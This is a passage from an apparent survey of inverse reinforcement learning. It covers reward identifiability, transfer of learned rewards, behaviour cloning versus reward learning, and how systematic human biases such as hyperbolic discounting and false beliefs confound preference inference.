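Adversarial IRL, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018, builds this assumption into a neural network. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from GAIL's contest between a policy and a discriminator, but gave the discriminator a fixed form:

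D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Both g and h are learned. The function h absorbs the shaping, and after training the observer discards it and keeps g as the reward. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the optimal g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant. If f is learned without this structure, it converges to ln π(a | s), which rewards the agent for acting as the demonstrator did.

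Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one simulated environment and training a new policy on it in another. In the first task, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a maze, and in the new environment it had to go right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

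| What the agent used in the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, carried over unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. Rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which it never did in the demonstrations. Its score was only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. An older adversarial method that judged whole runs at once scored between −40 and −45 on both tasks, whether or not its reward included actions. It had done poorly even in the original environments, and restricting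 the reward to states can't fix a failure to learn the task.

Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, adversarial IRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions and 891.9 with a reward on states alone, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.2. A reward on states alone can't penalize effort, for example, and many real preferences concern how someone does a thing as well as the result.

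Fu and colleagues also gave a condition under which a state-only reward is identifiable, but Cao and colleagues found that it was not precise enough about the role of actions. For example, if an environment has only one action, an observer learns nothing about the reward by watching the agent, however the states connect. In the corrected condition, two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. When transitions are deterministic or the actions are varied enough, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked to each other.

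The left-right example fails this test. R and L are linked, because both are one step from the start, but the starting state is linked to neither. An observer can therefore add 1 to the reward of the starting state and subtract 2 from both R and L without changing the predictions. This altered reward still gives the right answer after the swap. It gives the wrong answer in an environment where the agent can also wait at the start, because waiting forever returns 2 under the altered reward and going to R returns 0.5. If the original environment had allowed waiting, the demonstrator's choice not to wait would have ruled out the altered reward.

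An observer can partly check the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward has to satisfy one equation for every state and action, with only one unknown per state. Most policies can't be explained by a state-only reward, so an observer who knows the policy and the transition probabilities well enough can discover that the demonstrator's reward also depends on actions.

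### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

Suppose the observer makes no assumption about actions but can watch the same demonstrator before and after the swap. Let u be how much more reward the demonstrator gets for "right" than for "left", and d how much more it gets for being in R than in L. In the original environment, the demonstrator goes right 62% of the time, so the log-odds of going right are 0.5 and u + 0.5d = 0.5. After the swap, the demonstrator goes left 62% of the time, so u − 0.5d = −0.5. The only solution is u = 0 and d = 1, which means the demonstrator wants to be in R and doesn't care which action leads there.

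A second demonstrator with the same reward and a different discount factor would work equally well. With γ = 0.9, the true reward predicts "right" 71% of the time, which gives u + 0.9d = 0.9 and the same solution. The shaped reward predicts 62% for any discount factor, because it is received immediately.

Cao and colleagues proved in general that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if an observer sees soft-optimal behaviour for it under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, that differ enough. For problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, much like those Kalman studied in 1964, any two different discount factors are enough. When they added a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25, to their 10-state test, the program recovered the true reward from all six starting points, up to a constant and some numerical error.

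A second environment helps little if it is nearly the same as the first. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.01d = 0.01. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in the estimate of how often one demonstrator goes right would then change d by about 1, which is as large as d itself. Changing the environment is usually more practical than changing the demonstrator, because it may be hard to find two people who differ in patience but want exactly the same things, and the theorem requires the observer to know both discount factors.

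A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. On the last step, the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward and the final outcome, and on the step before, one more reward. Changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches therefore help to separate present rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, proved that these changes can identify a reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows the value of the final state. The environment must also let the demonstrator reach every state in the same number of steps. If the demonstrator can only alternate between two groups of states, adding reward to one group and subtracting it from the other can leave the behaviour unchanged.

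In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose environments for demonstrations, since collecting them in many environments takes a lot of work. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as plain cycling did after 100. The full version caught up after about 60, and Villin and colleagues concluded that the first phase was longer than necessary.

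The algorithm often selected unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another. This would remain uncertain if every demonstration reached a goal.

Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 environments not used for training. The numbers are the worst loss compared with the demonstrator, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations in a set of ten training environments. "Uneven" means that some of the ten were much more alike than others.

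| Method | Evenly varied training set | Uneven training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. In the even set, cycling through varied environments accounted for nearly all of the improvement over single-environment IRL. In the uneven set, cycling reduced the loss by about 5 points, and choosing the environments carefully reduced it by another 7. When all the training environments gave the same information about the reward, the choice made no difference.

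Even with the guarantees in Villin and colleagues, if a new environment depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error. Their experiments used small, simulated environments and demonstrators built to be soft-optimal. A robotics laboratory can easily vary an object's weight or friction, as Villin and colleagues suggest, but someone studying commuters or patients usually has to use the environments that already exist.

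### When there is only one environment

An observer with only one set of demonstrations still has to pick a policy for the new environment. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider it too optimistic to pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, and possibly too cautious to guard against the worst one. They propose averaging over all the rewards that fit, within bounds. The average depends on a prior, and they show that one common prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Their own prior gives every policy equal weight.

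For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the average is ln π(a | s), apart from scale and a constant. This is because the unknown V in the formula from Cao and colleagues is as likely to be positive as negative, so its terms cancel and only the observed probabilities remain. An agent with this reward tries to repeat the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli confirmed this on a 10 × 10 grid where, in the new environment, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The agent still tended to choose the same arrows as the demonstrator.

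In the left-right example, the average reward is −0.47 for "right" and −0.97 for "left", so the agent chooses "right" after the swap and ends up in L. This choice is correct if the demonstrator liked pressing a particular button. Most people would instead guess that the demonstrator wanted to reach R, using knowledge about people that the prior was designed to leave out.

More data cannot replace that knowledge either. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) selects, from all the rewards that fit, the one with the smallest average squared size over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error in estimating this reward shrinks in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where N is the number of observed steps, d is the number of dimensions of the state, and β measures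 how smoothly the values of actions vary between states. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can improve on that rate in general.

With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data if the state has one dimension and 64 times as much if it has ten. An observer who collects all that data has an accurate estimate of the selected reward, but that reward may not be the demonstrator's own. Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule picks a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

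### Features that merely accompany success

The theorems above compare environments with the same states and actions, where only the transitions or the discount factor differ. A new environment may also contain states that the old one did not. The reward function then has to assign them values based on their features, and these values can be wrong even if the function was correct for every state in the original environment.

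Suppose the courier likes the motorway because it is fast, and the observer also records whether each route passes a filling station. Only the motorway route does. The two features have the same values on all three routes, so the ten trips determine only the sum of their weights, ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Maximum-entropy IRL, starting with both weights at zero, raises them equally and stops at about 0.90 each. A penalty on the total absolute size of the weights doesn't help, because every split of the sum into two positive weights has the same total.

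In another city, the courier chooses between a motorway with no filling station and a back street with one. The learned weights give both routes the same score, and so predict an even split. The real courier would choose the motorway six times as often as the back street. Another thousand trips in the first city would make the estimated sum of the weights more precise but would not change the predicted even split.

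Restricting the reward to states doesn't prevent this mistake, because the filling station is a valid feature of a state. The mistake can also go unnoticed for a long time, because the reward predicts behaviour correctly wherever the two features occur together. Christiano's imagined video game, in which collecting a star becomes a sign that the player is human, involves a similar confusion between what goes with good play and what makes it good. A neural network that learns a reward from camera images can rely on many more features of this kind, such as the lighting in the room where someone recorded the demonstrations.

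If the courier could take a route past a filling station away from the motorway but seldom does, IRL can separate the effects of filling stations and motorways on the reward, because it compares the chosen route with the alternatives. An observer who suspects that two features are confounded can look for, or arrange, a choice that separates them. This is harder when nobody thought to separate the features, or when the observer never recorded one of them.

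## Is learning a reward better than copying actions?

One of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of copying actions is that a reward can transfer to new environments. Abbeel and Ng called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They described this as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning and supported it in a footnote with an example from biomechanics, where a rule as simple as keeping movements smooth accounts for how primates move their limbs. The Gradient attributes almost the same words to Ng and Russell.

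If rewards are succinct, a learner should need fewer demonstrations to learn one than to copy actions. If they are robust, errors should build up less over a long task. The evidence on transfer is mixed. A reward carries over reliably only with varied demonstrations or correct assumptions, and in Villin and colleagues' mazes, a reward learned in one environment did worse than cloning the demonstrator's actions. A learner with a reward might also outperform the demonstrator, which a faithful copy can't do.

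### Compounding error

A clone learns what to do in the states the demonstrator visited. A careful driver hardly ever drifts towards the curb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering away from it. If the clone makes a small mistake and drifts that way, it has little to go on, makes a larger mistake, and drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays on the road, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a wrong action at each step, and never recovers from one. It loses an average of 0.5 reward over 100 steps and 48 over 1,000 steps. The loss grows almost a hundredfold when the task is ten times longer, because a longer task has more chances for a mistake and more reward to lose after one.

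Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the older theory behind this. Let H be the number of steps in the task, R the largest possible total reward, and L the share of steps on which the clone disagrees with the demonstrator, measured along the demonstrator's own runs. Apart from a constant factor, the clone's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most R·H·L. If the clone comes from a class of N candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, n demonstrations bring L down to about log(N)/n, which gives

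shortfall ≲ R · H · log(N) / n

When each step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows with the square of the task's length. A task twice as long may then need four times as many demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010) found tasks with only three states in which the shortfall reaches R·H·L.

One remedy is to keep the demonstrator involved. In an algorithm called DAgger, the clone acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each state the clone reached, and the clone trains on those answers too. The factor R in the bound then becomes μ, the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately. μ is small if the worst mistake is a slight drift within a lane, but as large as R if a mistake can send the car off a cliff. The demonstrator must be available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible.

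Learning a reward is another remedy. If a car has a penalty for nearing the curb and a model of its own steering, it can plan a way back to the lane from a position that appears in no demonstration.

### Cloning whole runs

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without a reward or further help from the demonstrator. The clone has to be trained with log loss, which means choosing the policy with the largest sum of log π(a | s) over all the recorded steps. If the demonstrator is deterministic and among the N candidates, the shortfall is then at most about R log(N)/n. The number of steps, H, affects this bound only through R, so when each step can earn up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

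This works because the policy with the lowest log loss also makes the recorded runs as a whole most probable. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses, and the candidate policy doesn't affect how the environment responds to a given action.

Longer demonstrations also contain more evidence. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the demonstrator on one step in 10,000. A 95% chance of seeing a disagreement requires about 300 demonstrations of 100 steps, but only about 30 of 1,000 steps. So although a clone has more chances to go wrong on a longer task, each demonstration also rules out more of the candidates that would go wrong. At either length, a candidate that has matched the demonstrator throughout n demonstrations probably goes wrong on no more than about 3 runs in n. With many candidates, the 3 is replaced by a number that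 grows with log(N), where N is the number of candidates.

The result requires a single policy for all steps. If the clone learns a separate policy for each step, each demonstration contains only one example for each policy, and the extra factor of H returns. Quadratic growth can also return when the demonstrator acts partly at random and each step can earn up to 1, although growth stays linear if recovering from a mistake loses little reward. This matters for comparisons with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator that acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues proved that in these cases too, methods such as DAgger can't improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions about the policies.

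They tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game BeamRider, varying the number of steps. With rewards scaled to the length of the task, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with length on the walker and shrank slightly in BeamRider. A simpler test on text generation gave broadly the same result. The demonstrators in the walker and Atari tests were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which a neural network can probably represent more easily than a person's behavior.

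The size of the policy class also helps explain why cloning did so badly in the 2004 gridworld. The cell-by-cell copier had to choose among 4^16,384 policies, so log(N) was about 22,700, while the reward had only 64 weights. The copiers with one rule per region had far fewer policies, but the demonstrator's wasn't among them.

### When the growth returns

A clone often can't represent its demonstrator exactly. The network may be too small, or the demonstrator may look in a mirror while the clone has only a forward camera. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that log loss can then lose its advantage. They compared the clone's runs with the demonstrator's using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. Even if some policy in the class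 comes within ε² of the demonstrator, minimizing log loss can produce one whose distance is of order ε²H, where H is the number of steps in the task. If ε² is 0.0001, a guarantee of that order is useful for a task of ten steps but worthless for one of 10,000.

Log loss heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to any action the demonstrator took. A policy that is slightly wrong at every step can therefore score better than one that is right on nearly all runs but fails badly on a few.

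The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that stays within a constant factor of the best policy in the class, however long the task is, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the DAgger family, can be worse than the best policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that, for a simple class of sequence models, no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard assumption from cryptography. With only two possible actions per step, an algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number by using more computation.

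Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied the case where the demonstrator sees more than the learner. Their demonstrators controlled simulated walkers, including a dog and a humanoid, with full knowledge of the body's state, while the learners saw only the last few camera images. In their theoretical model, imitation is competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning when the body responds predictably. When its responses are partly random, the learner can't work out the exact state from the images, and some error remains however much it practises. In the experiments, imitation also became less competitive as the researchers added noise to the motors.

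Reinforcement learning does better there because it can find behaviour that suits the learner's own sensors, such as slowing down before a corner that the demonstrator could see around but the learner can't. An apprentice with a learned reward could in principle do the same. But Song and colleagues gave the reinforcement learner the true reward, so their results show how much a correct reward helps.

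Continuous control is harder still, because a copied steering angle is never exactly right. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) found smooth control problems in which a clone's error grows exponentially with the length of the task. If every step multiplies an error by 1.1, a hundred steps multiply it by almost 14,000. The demonstrators in these problems are stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away, but a clone that reacts slightly differently may be unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result.

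Some systems, such as a pole balanced on a hand, are unstable without constant correction. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for these systems, no algorithm that learns only from recordings of the demonstrator's ordinary runs can avoid exponentially growing errors on every problem. The theorem applies to IRL algorithms that have only these recordings, but not to those that also have a model of the system.

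Roboticists have mostly dealt with compounding error by changing how they clone actions, without learning a reward. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before using a new observation. Zhang and colleagues proved that this keeps the error from growing exponentially when the system is already stable, as a robot arm with a good low-level controller often is. For other systems, they recommend adding small random disturbances while the demonstrator acts, so that the recordings include corrections. This did as well as methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator on a simulated running robot, and was more reliable on a humanoid.

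Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that almost every leading robot policy now uses action chunking. They tested explanations for its success on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and then on other simulated tasks and real robots. Reduced compounding error explained only part of the benefit. On the 90 tasks, a person's action was easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier, and a policy that acted on such old observations did as well as one that used chunks. People evidently react with a lag, which a policy based on the current image can't represent. Standard IRL has the same problem because it assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, who also chooses from the current state. In some other settings, chunking had a further advantage because predicting an action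 from several different delays works like averaging several models.

### When many answers are correct

The theoretical case for learning a reward is strongest for tasks with many good solutions. A correct mathematical proof, for example, can be worded in millions of ways. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees questions with one good answer to each, then must answer new questions. It treats a whole answer as a single action, so errors cannot compound.

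The guarantees for cloning require the demonstrator's policy to belong to a small known class. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the reward, which marks each answer as right or wrong, belongs to a small known class, and they let the demonstrator choose among the right answers in any way. If the demonstrator is always right, this is the weaker assumption. Marking as right every answer a policy might give converts that policy into a reward, so a short list of policies becomes an equally short list of rewards. Converting rewards into policies can produce a far longer list, because one reward can allow many optimal policies. With ten questions and three right answers to each, a single reward allows about 280 million, even counting only policies that choose with equal probability from some subset of the right answers to each question.

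Maximum likelihood can produce a clone that is usually wrong, even when the demonstrator is always right. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. Under reward A, answers 1 to 11 are right, and under reward B, answers 11 to 20 are right. Reward A is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives answer 11, which is right under both. To keep the class of policies small, the observer assumes that the demonstrator chooses evenly among the right answers. Answer 11 then has a probability of 1/11 under A and 1/10 under B, so maximum likelihood selects B. The resulting clone chooses evenly from answers 11 to 20 and is wrong nine times in ten. More demonstrations only increase the likelihood of B relative to A. A learner that looked for an answer that is right under both rewards would give answer 11 every time.

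Dropping the assumption about even choices solves that example but creates a different problem. Suppose "yes" is the only right answer to every question, but the observer also considers a reward under which "no" is right too. Demonstrations that are all "yes" fit both rewards perfectly. On a new question, a policy that answers "no" then has the same likelihood as one that answers "yes", so maximum likelihood may pick either, even though "yes" is right under both rewards. A sensible tie-breaking rule would help in this case.

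The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose starts by giving every reward in the class a weight of 1. For each question, it then goes through these steps:

1. Give the answer with the most support, where an answer's support is the total weight of the rewards that mark it as right.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every reward that marks it as wrong to zero.
3. Double the weight of every remaining reward that marks the learner's own answer as wrong.

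The doubling works, even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, because the total weight can't rise. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the rewards the learner doubles weigh no more than the rewards it has just removed. Every real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, and that weight can't exceed the total. If the class has M rewards, the total starts at M, so the learner makes at most log₂ M mistakes. For a million rewards, that is at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of questions. Without the doubling, the same voting scheme can make about half a million.

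After training, the learner answers questions using the weights from a randomly chosen point in its run through the n demonstrations. The table gives the order of the learner's shortfall, without constants and minor terms.

| Method | What has to come from a small class | Demonstrator always optimal | Any demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Policy (N candidates) | log(N)/n | √(log(N)/n) |
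| Weighted vote over rewards | Reward (M candidates) | log(M)/n | √(log(M)/n) |
| The 2007 game, adapted to single answers | Reward (M candidates) | √(log(M)/n) | √(log(M)/n) |

With an optimal demonstrator, halving the shortfall takes twice as many demonstrations with the weighted vote and four times as many with Syed and Schapire's game-based algorithm, which is otherwise similar. The rates for maximum likelihood and the weighted vote have the same form, so the vote's advantage depends entirely on how much smaller M can be than N.

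The learner never settles on a single reward. It looks for answers that do well under every reward it hasn't ruled out, and Joshi and colleagues argue that recovering the true reward from demonstrations alone is impossible in their setting. They put Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in the same category as their own and distinguish both from IRL. Their result therefore supports assuming that a simple reward exists, but not the idea that the learner has to find it.

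### When IRL and cloning coincide

Cloning the courier gives probabilities of 0.6 for the motorway, 0.3 for the park road and 0.1 for the back streets. The natural logarithms of these are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Adding 2.30 to each gives 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the same rewards that maximum-entropy IRL assigned to the three routes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved a general version of this in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

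They consider IRL as a search for the reward r that solves

min_r max_π [ return of π under r − demonstrator's return under r + βH(π) ]

where H(π) is here the causal entropy of the policy and β sets how much randomness counts. The solution is the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best soft-optimal policy. Maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL both start from this problem.

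A soft-optimal policy satisfies β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding this up over a run, and cancelling the values that appear twice, gives

−β Σ log π(a | s) = J*(r) − Σ r(s, a) + luck

J*(r) is the best achievable return, including the entropy bonus. The left side is the log loss cloning minimises, and J*(r) − Σ r(s, a) is the loss IRL minimises. The luck term sums how much better or worse each new state was than the average the agent could expect. It averages to zero, so with unlimited data IRL gives the same answer as maximum likelihood applied to the soft-optimal policies of the candidate rewards. If nothing in the environment is random, the luck term is always zero and the two methods agree for any number of demonstrations.

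Conversely, cloning with a given class of policies is equivalent to IRL with the rewards β log π(a | s) for policies π in that class, provided these logarithms are bounded. An agent gets these rewards for copying the demonstrator, so they transfer badly.

The choice between IRL and cloning therefore depends on whether an observer finds it more natural to specify a class of rewards or a class of policies, and the learning rates reflect this. For a reward with d weights, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the squared error in the weights and the extra mismatch between the apprentice's runs and the demonstrator's both fall as 1/n. Earlier analyses of IRL had shown only 1/√n for the mismatch. In a deterministic environment where the demonstrator fits the model, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate. But cloning has the same rate, d/n, if the logarithms of the demonstrator's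 action probabilities depend in a similarly simple way on d features. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prefer IRL when a few weights describe the reward and the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning when the policy is simple and no reward in the class would produce it.

The theorem measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour, and it requires every change in the weights to have some effect on behaviour. The motorway and the filling station violate this condition because they always occur together, so the theorem's rate can apply only to the sum of their weights.

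The equivalence also limits how robust IRL can be. In a deterministic environment, this kind of IRL is log-loss cloning with a particular class of policies. If that class doesn't contain the demonstrator, the growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found can affect IRL too.

### What a reward adds and what it costs

Learning a reward helps most when the reward is much simpler than the behaviour it produces. A single penalty for collisions implies different steering in millions of traffic situations, while a policy that copies actions has to learn the steering from examples. Habits, however, are often simpler than any reward that would explain them. A commuter who always turns left out of the station follows a simple policy, but a reward that explains the turn may require a map of the town, or may not exist.

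The environment's dynamics are a second source of information, which cloning doesn't use. They let a planner choose well in a state that no demonstration covers. Knowing the dynamics adds very little when a program writes text, because the next state is always the text so far plus one more word. They matter more for a car on a wet road, where they determine whether braking late is safe.

Planning with a reward can also produce better behaviour than the demonstrator's, but only if the observer is right about why the demonstrator fell short. Under the maximum-entropy weights, the first courier's mix of routes averages a reward of 1.40 per trip, while always taking the motorway gives 1.79. A second courier who always takes the motorway improves on the first if the first chose other routes by mistake. But if the first was avoiding roadworks that the observer couldn't see, as in the economists'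 version of the model, the second does worse by ln(10/6), or about 0.51 per trip. Syed and Schapire's apprentice outperformed its demonstrators only because the researchers had specified which features were good.

These methods take far more computation than cloning, which fits a policy to the recordings once, without interacting with the environment. The algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire must solve an MDP in every round. Ho, Gupta and Ermon observed in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that such methods don't carry over directly to large environments, and that their performance can drop sharply if the planner's solutions aren't optimal. The learner of Joshi and colleagues is worse in this respect, since a direct implementation has to store a weight for every reward in the class, and there are about 10⁹⁶ rewards if each is described by ten 32-bit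 numbers.

Random transitions also make it harder to choose an algorithm. The min-max form of IRL remains a convex problem, so small steps lead to the best solution, but it may need more demonstrations than maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood over soft-optimal policies is no longer convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any IRL algorithm can be fast while using as few demonstrations as possible, even in small problems.

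The planner also needs a model or simulator, and an apprentice that trains in an inaccurate one learns to do well in the wrong environment. For example, a driving simulator has to predict how other drivers will respond to manoeuvres the demonstrator never tried, but recordings of the demonstrator contain little information about that.

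## What happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes?

The soft-optimal model can account for random mistakes. If the courier took the back streets once by mistake, and mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, then more demonstrations give a better estimate of the reward.

Many human errors are systematic rather than random. Someone who has a false belief or plans only a few steps ahead will make the same mistake each time the situation recurs. More demonstrations then make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

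### An error that looks like a preference

Suppose route D, which has both the motorway and the park, was open all along but the courier had never heard of it. The true weights are then the 1.79 and 1.10 that fit the three familiar routes, but an observer who assumes the courier knew about all four infers 0.41 and −0.85.

The observer now believes the courier dislikes the park. If roadworks closed both motorway routes, the observer would expect the courier to take the park road on 30% of trips and the back streets on 70%, but the courier would actually take the park road on 75%. Another thousand trips would not correct the error, because the courier would still never take route D.

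Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would recognise this as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A soft-optimal model can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. An observer who blames impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

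### Temptation

A fixed discount factor γ discounts rewards exponentially, but psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose k = 1, the doughnuts are worth 6 to her and the café is worth 10.

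| Where Alice is | Value of doughnuts | Value of café |
|---|---|---|
| Start: shop 3 steps away, café 5 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Shop door: café 2 steps away | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because each step towards the shop multiplies both values by the same number. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and looks only at where Alice eats will conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

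Alice's route suggests otherwise, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to her starting point, and someone who wanted doughnuts all along should have gone there. Evans and colleagues call her "naive" because she plans as if her later self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", meaning that she expects to be tempted, so she avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

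Evans and colleagues wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, given the observed route. It covers both naive and sophisticated diners. They gave it three of one diner's outings, two that ended with doughnuts and one that ended at the café by the long route. The program calculated a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting gave doughnuts the higher probability. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. Both figures are close to an even split, and the people's guesses may be wrong.

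People's explanations depended on what else they knew. In another experiment, 120 people had already seen outings that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for a diner's route. Another 71 saw a single route without this history and did not know how well informed the diner was. They more often explained the route by a false belief or a simple preference. For example, the diner might have gone the long way to reach a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

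### Beliefs and preferences together

The noodle shop example shows why it is hard to infer beliefs and preferences at the same time. If the diner thinks the shop is open with probability p, and noodles are worth U to her, the expected value of going there is pU. A walk that makes sense only if pU is at least 2 could mean that she is certain the shop is open and mildly likes noodles (p = 1, U = 2), or that she thinks it is probably closed but loves noodles (p = 0.2, U = 10). Evans and colleagues' program keeps both explanations and assigns each a probability.

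An observer who knows either a person's beliefs or their preferences can infer the other, as in the study of tennis servers' beliefs. According to Rawat and Rust, as of 2026, researchers in both economics and machine learning usually infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally given their beliefs. If those beliefs are false and the observer doesn't know it, the estimated preferences will be wrong.

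### Any reward fits any behaviour

Evans and colleagues specified in advance which errors a person might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could instead infer the errors from behaviour, along with the reward. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner is the behavioural model, including all the person's skills and biases. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

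Their first theorem states that, for any policy π and any reward R, some planner maps R to π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every input. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour rules out no reward.

Less artificial planners cause the same problem. Suppose the courier's weights are −1.79 for the motorway and −1.10 for the park, and the courier tends to choose the worse route, with probabilities proportional to exp(−score). The back streets score 0, the motorway −1.79 and the park road −1.10, so the probabilities are in the ratio 1:6:3. This matches the observed split, but it implies that the courier dislikes the motorway most and takes it most often. Demonstrations in several environments can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping but not this one, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the predictions unchanged in every environment.

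An assistant that doesn't know whether R or −R is the right reward can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. A policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy. For any policy, the regret under R plus the regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R, so the assistant loses at least half of that gap under at least one of the two rewards.

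### Does a preference for simplicity help?

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and scientists usually reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that three "degenerate" explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. For the courier, these would be:

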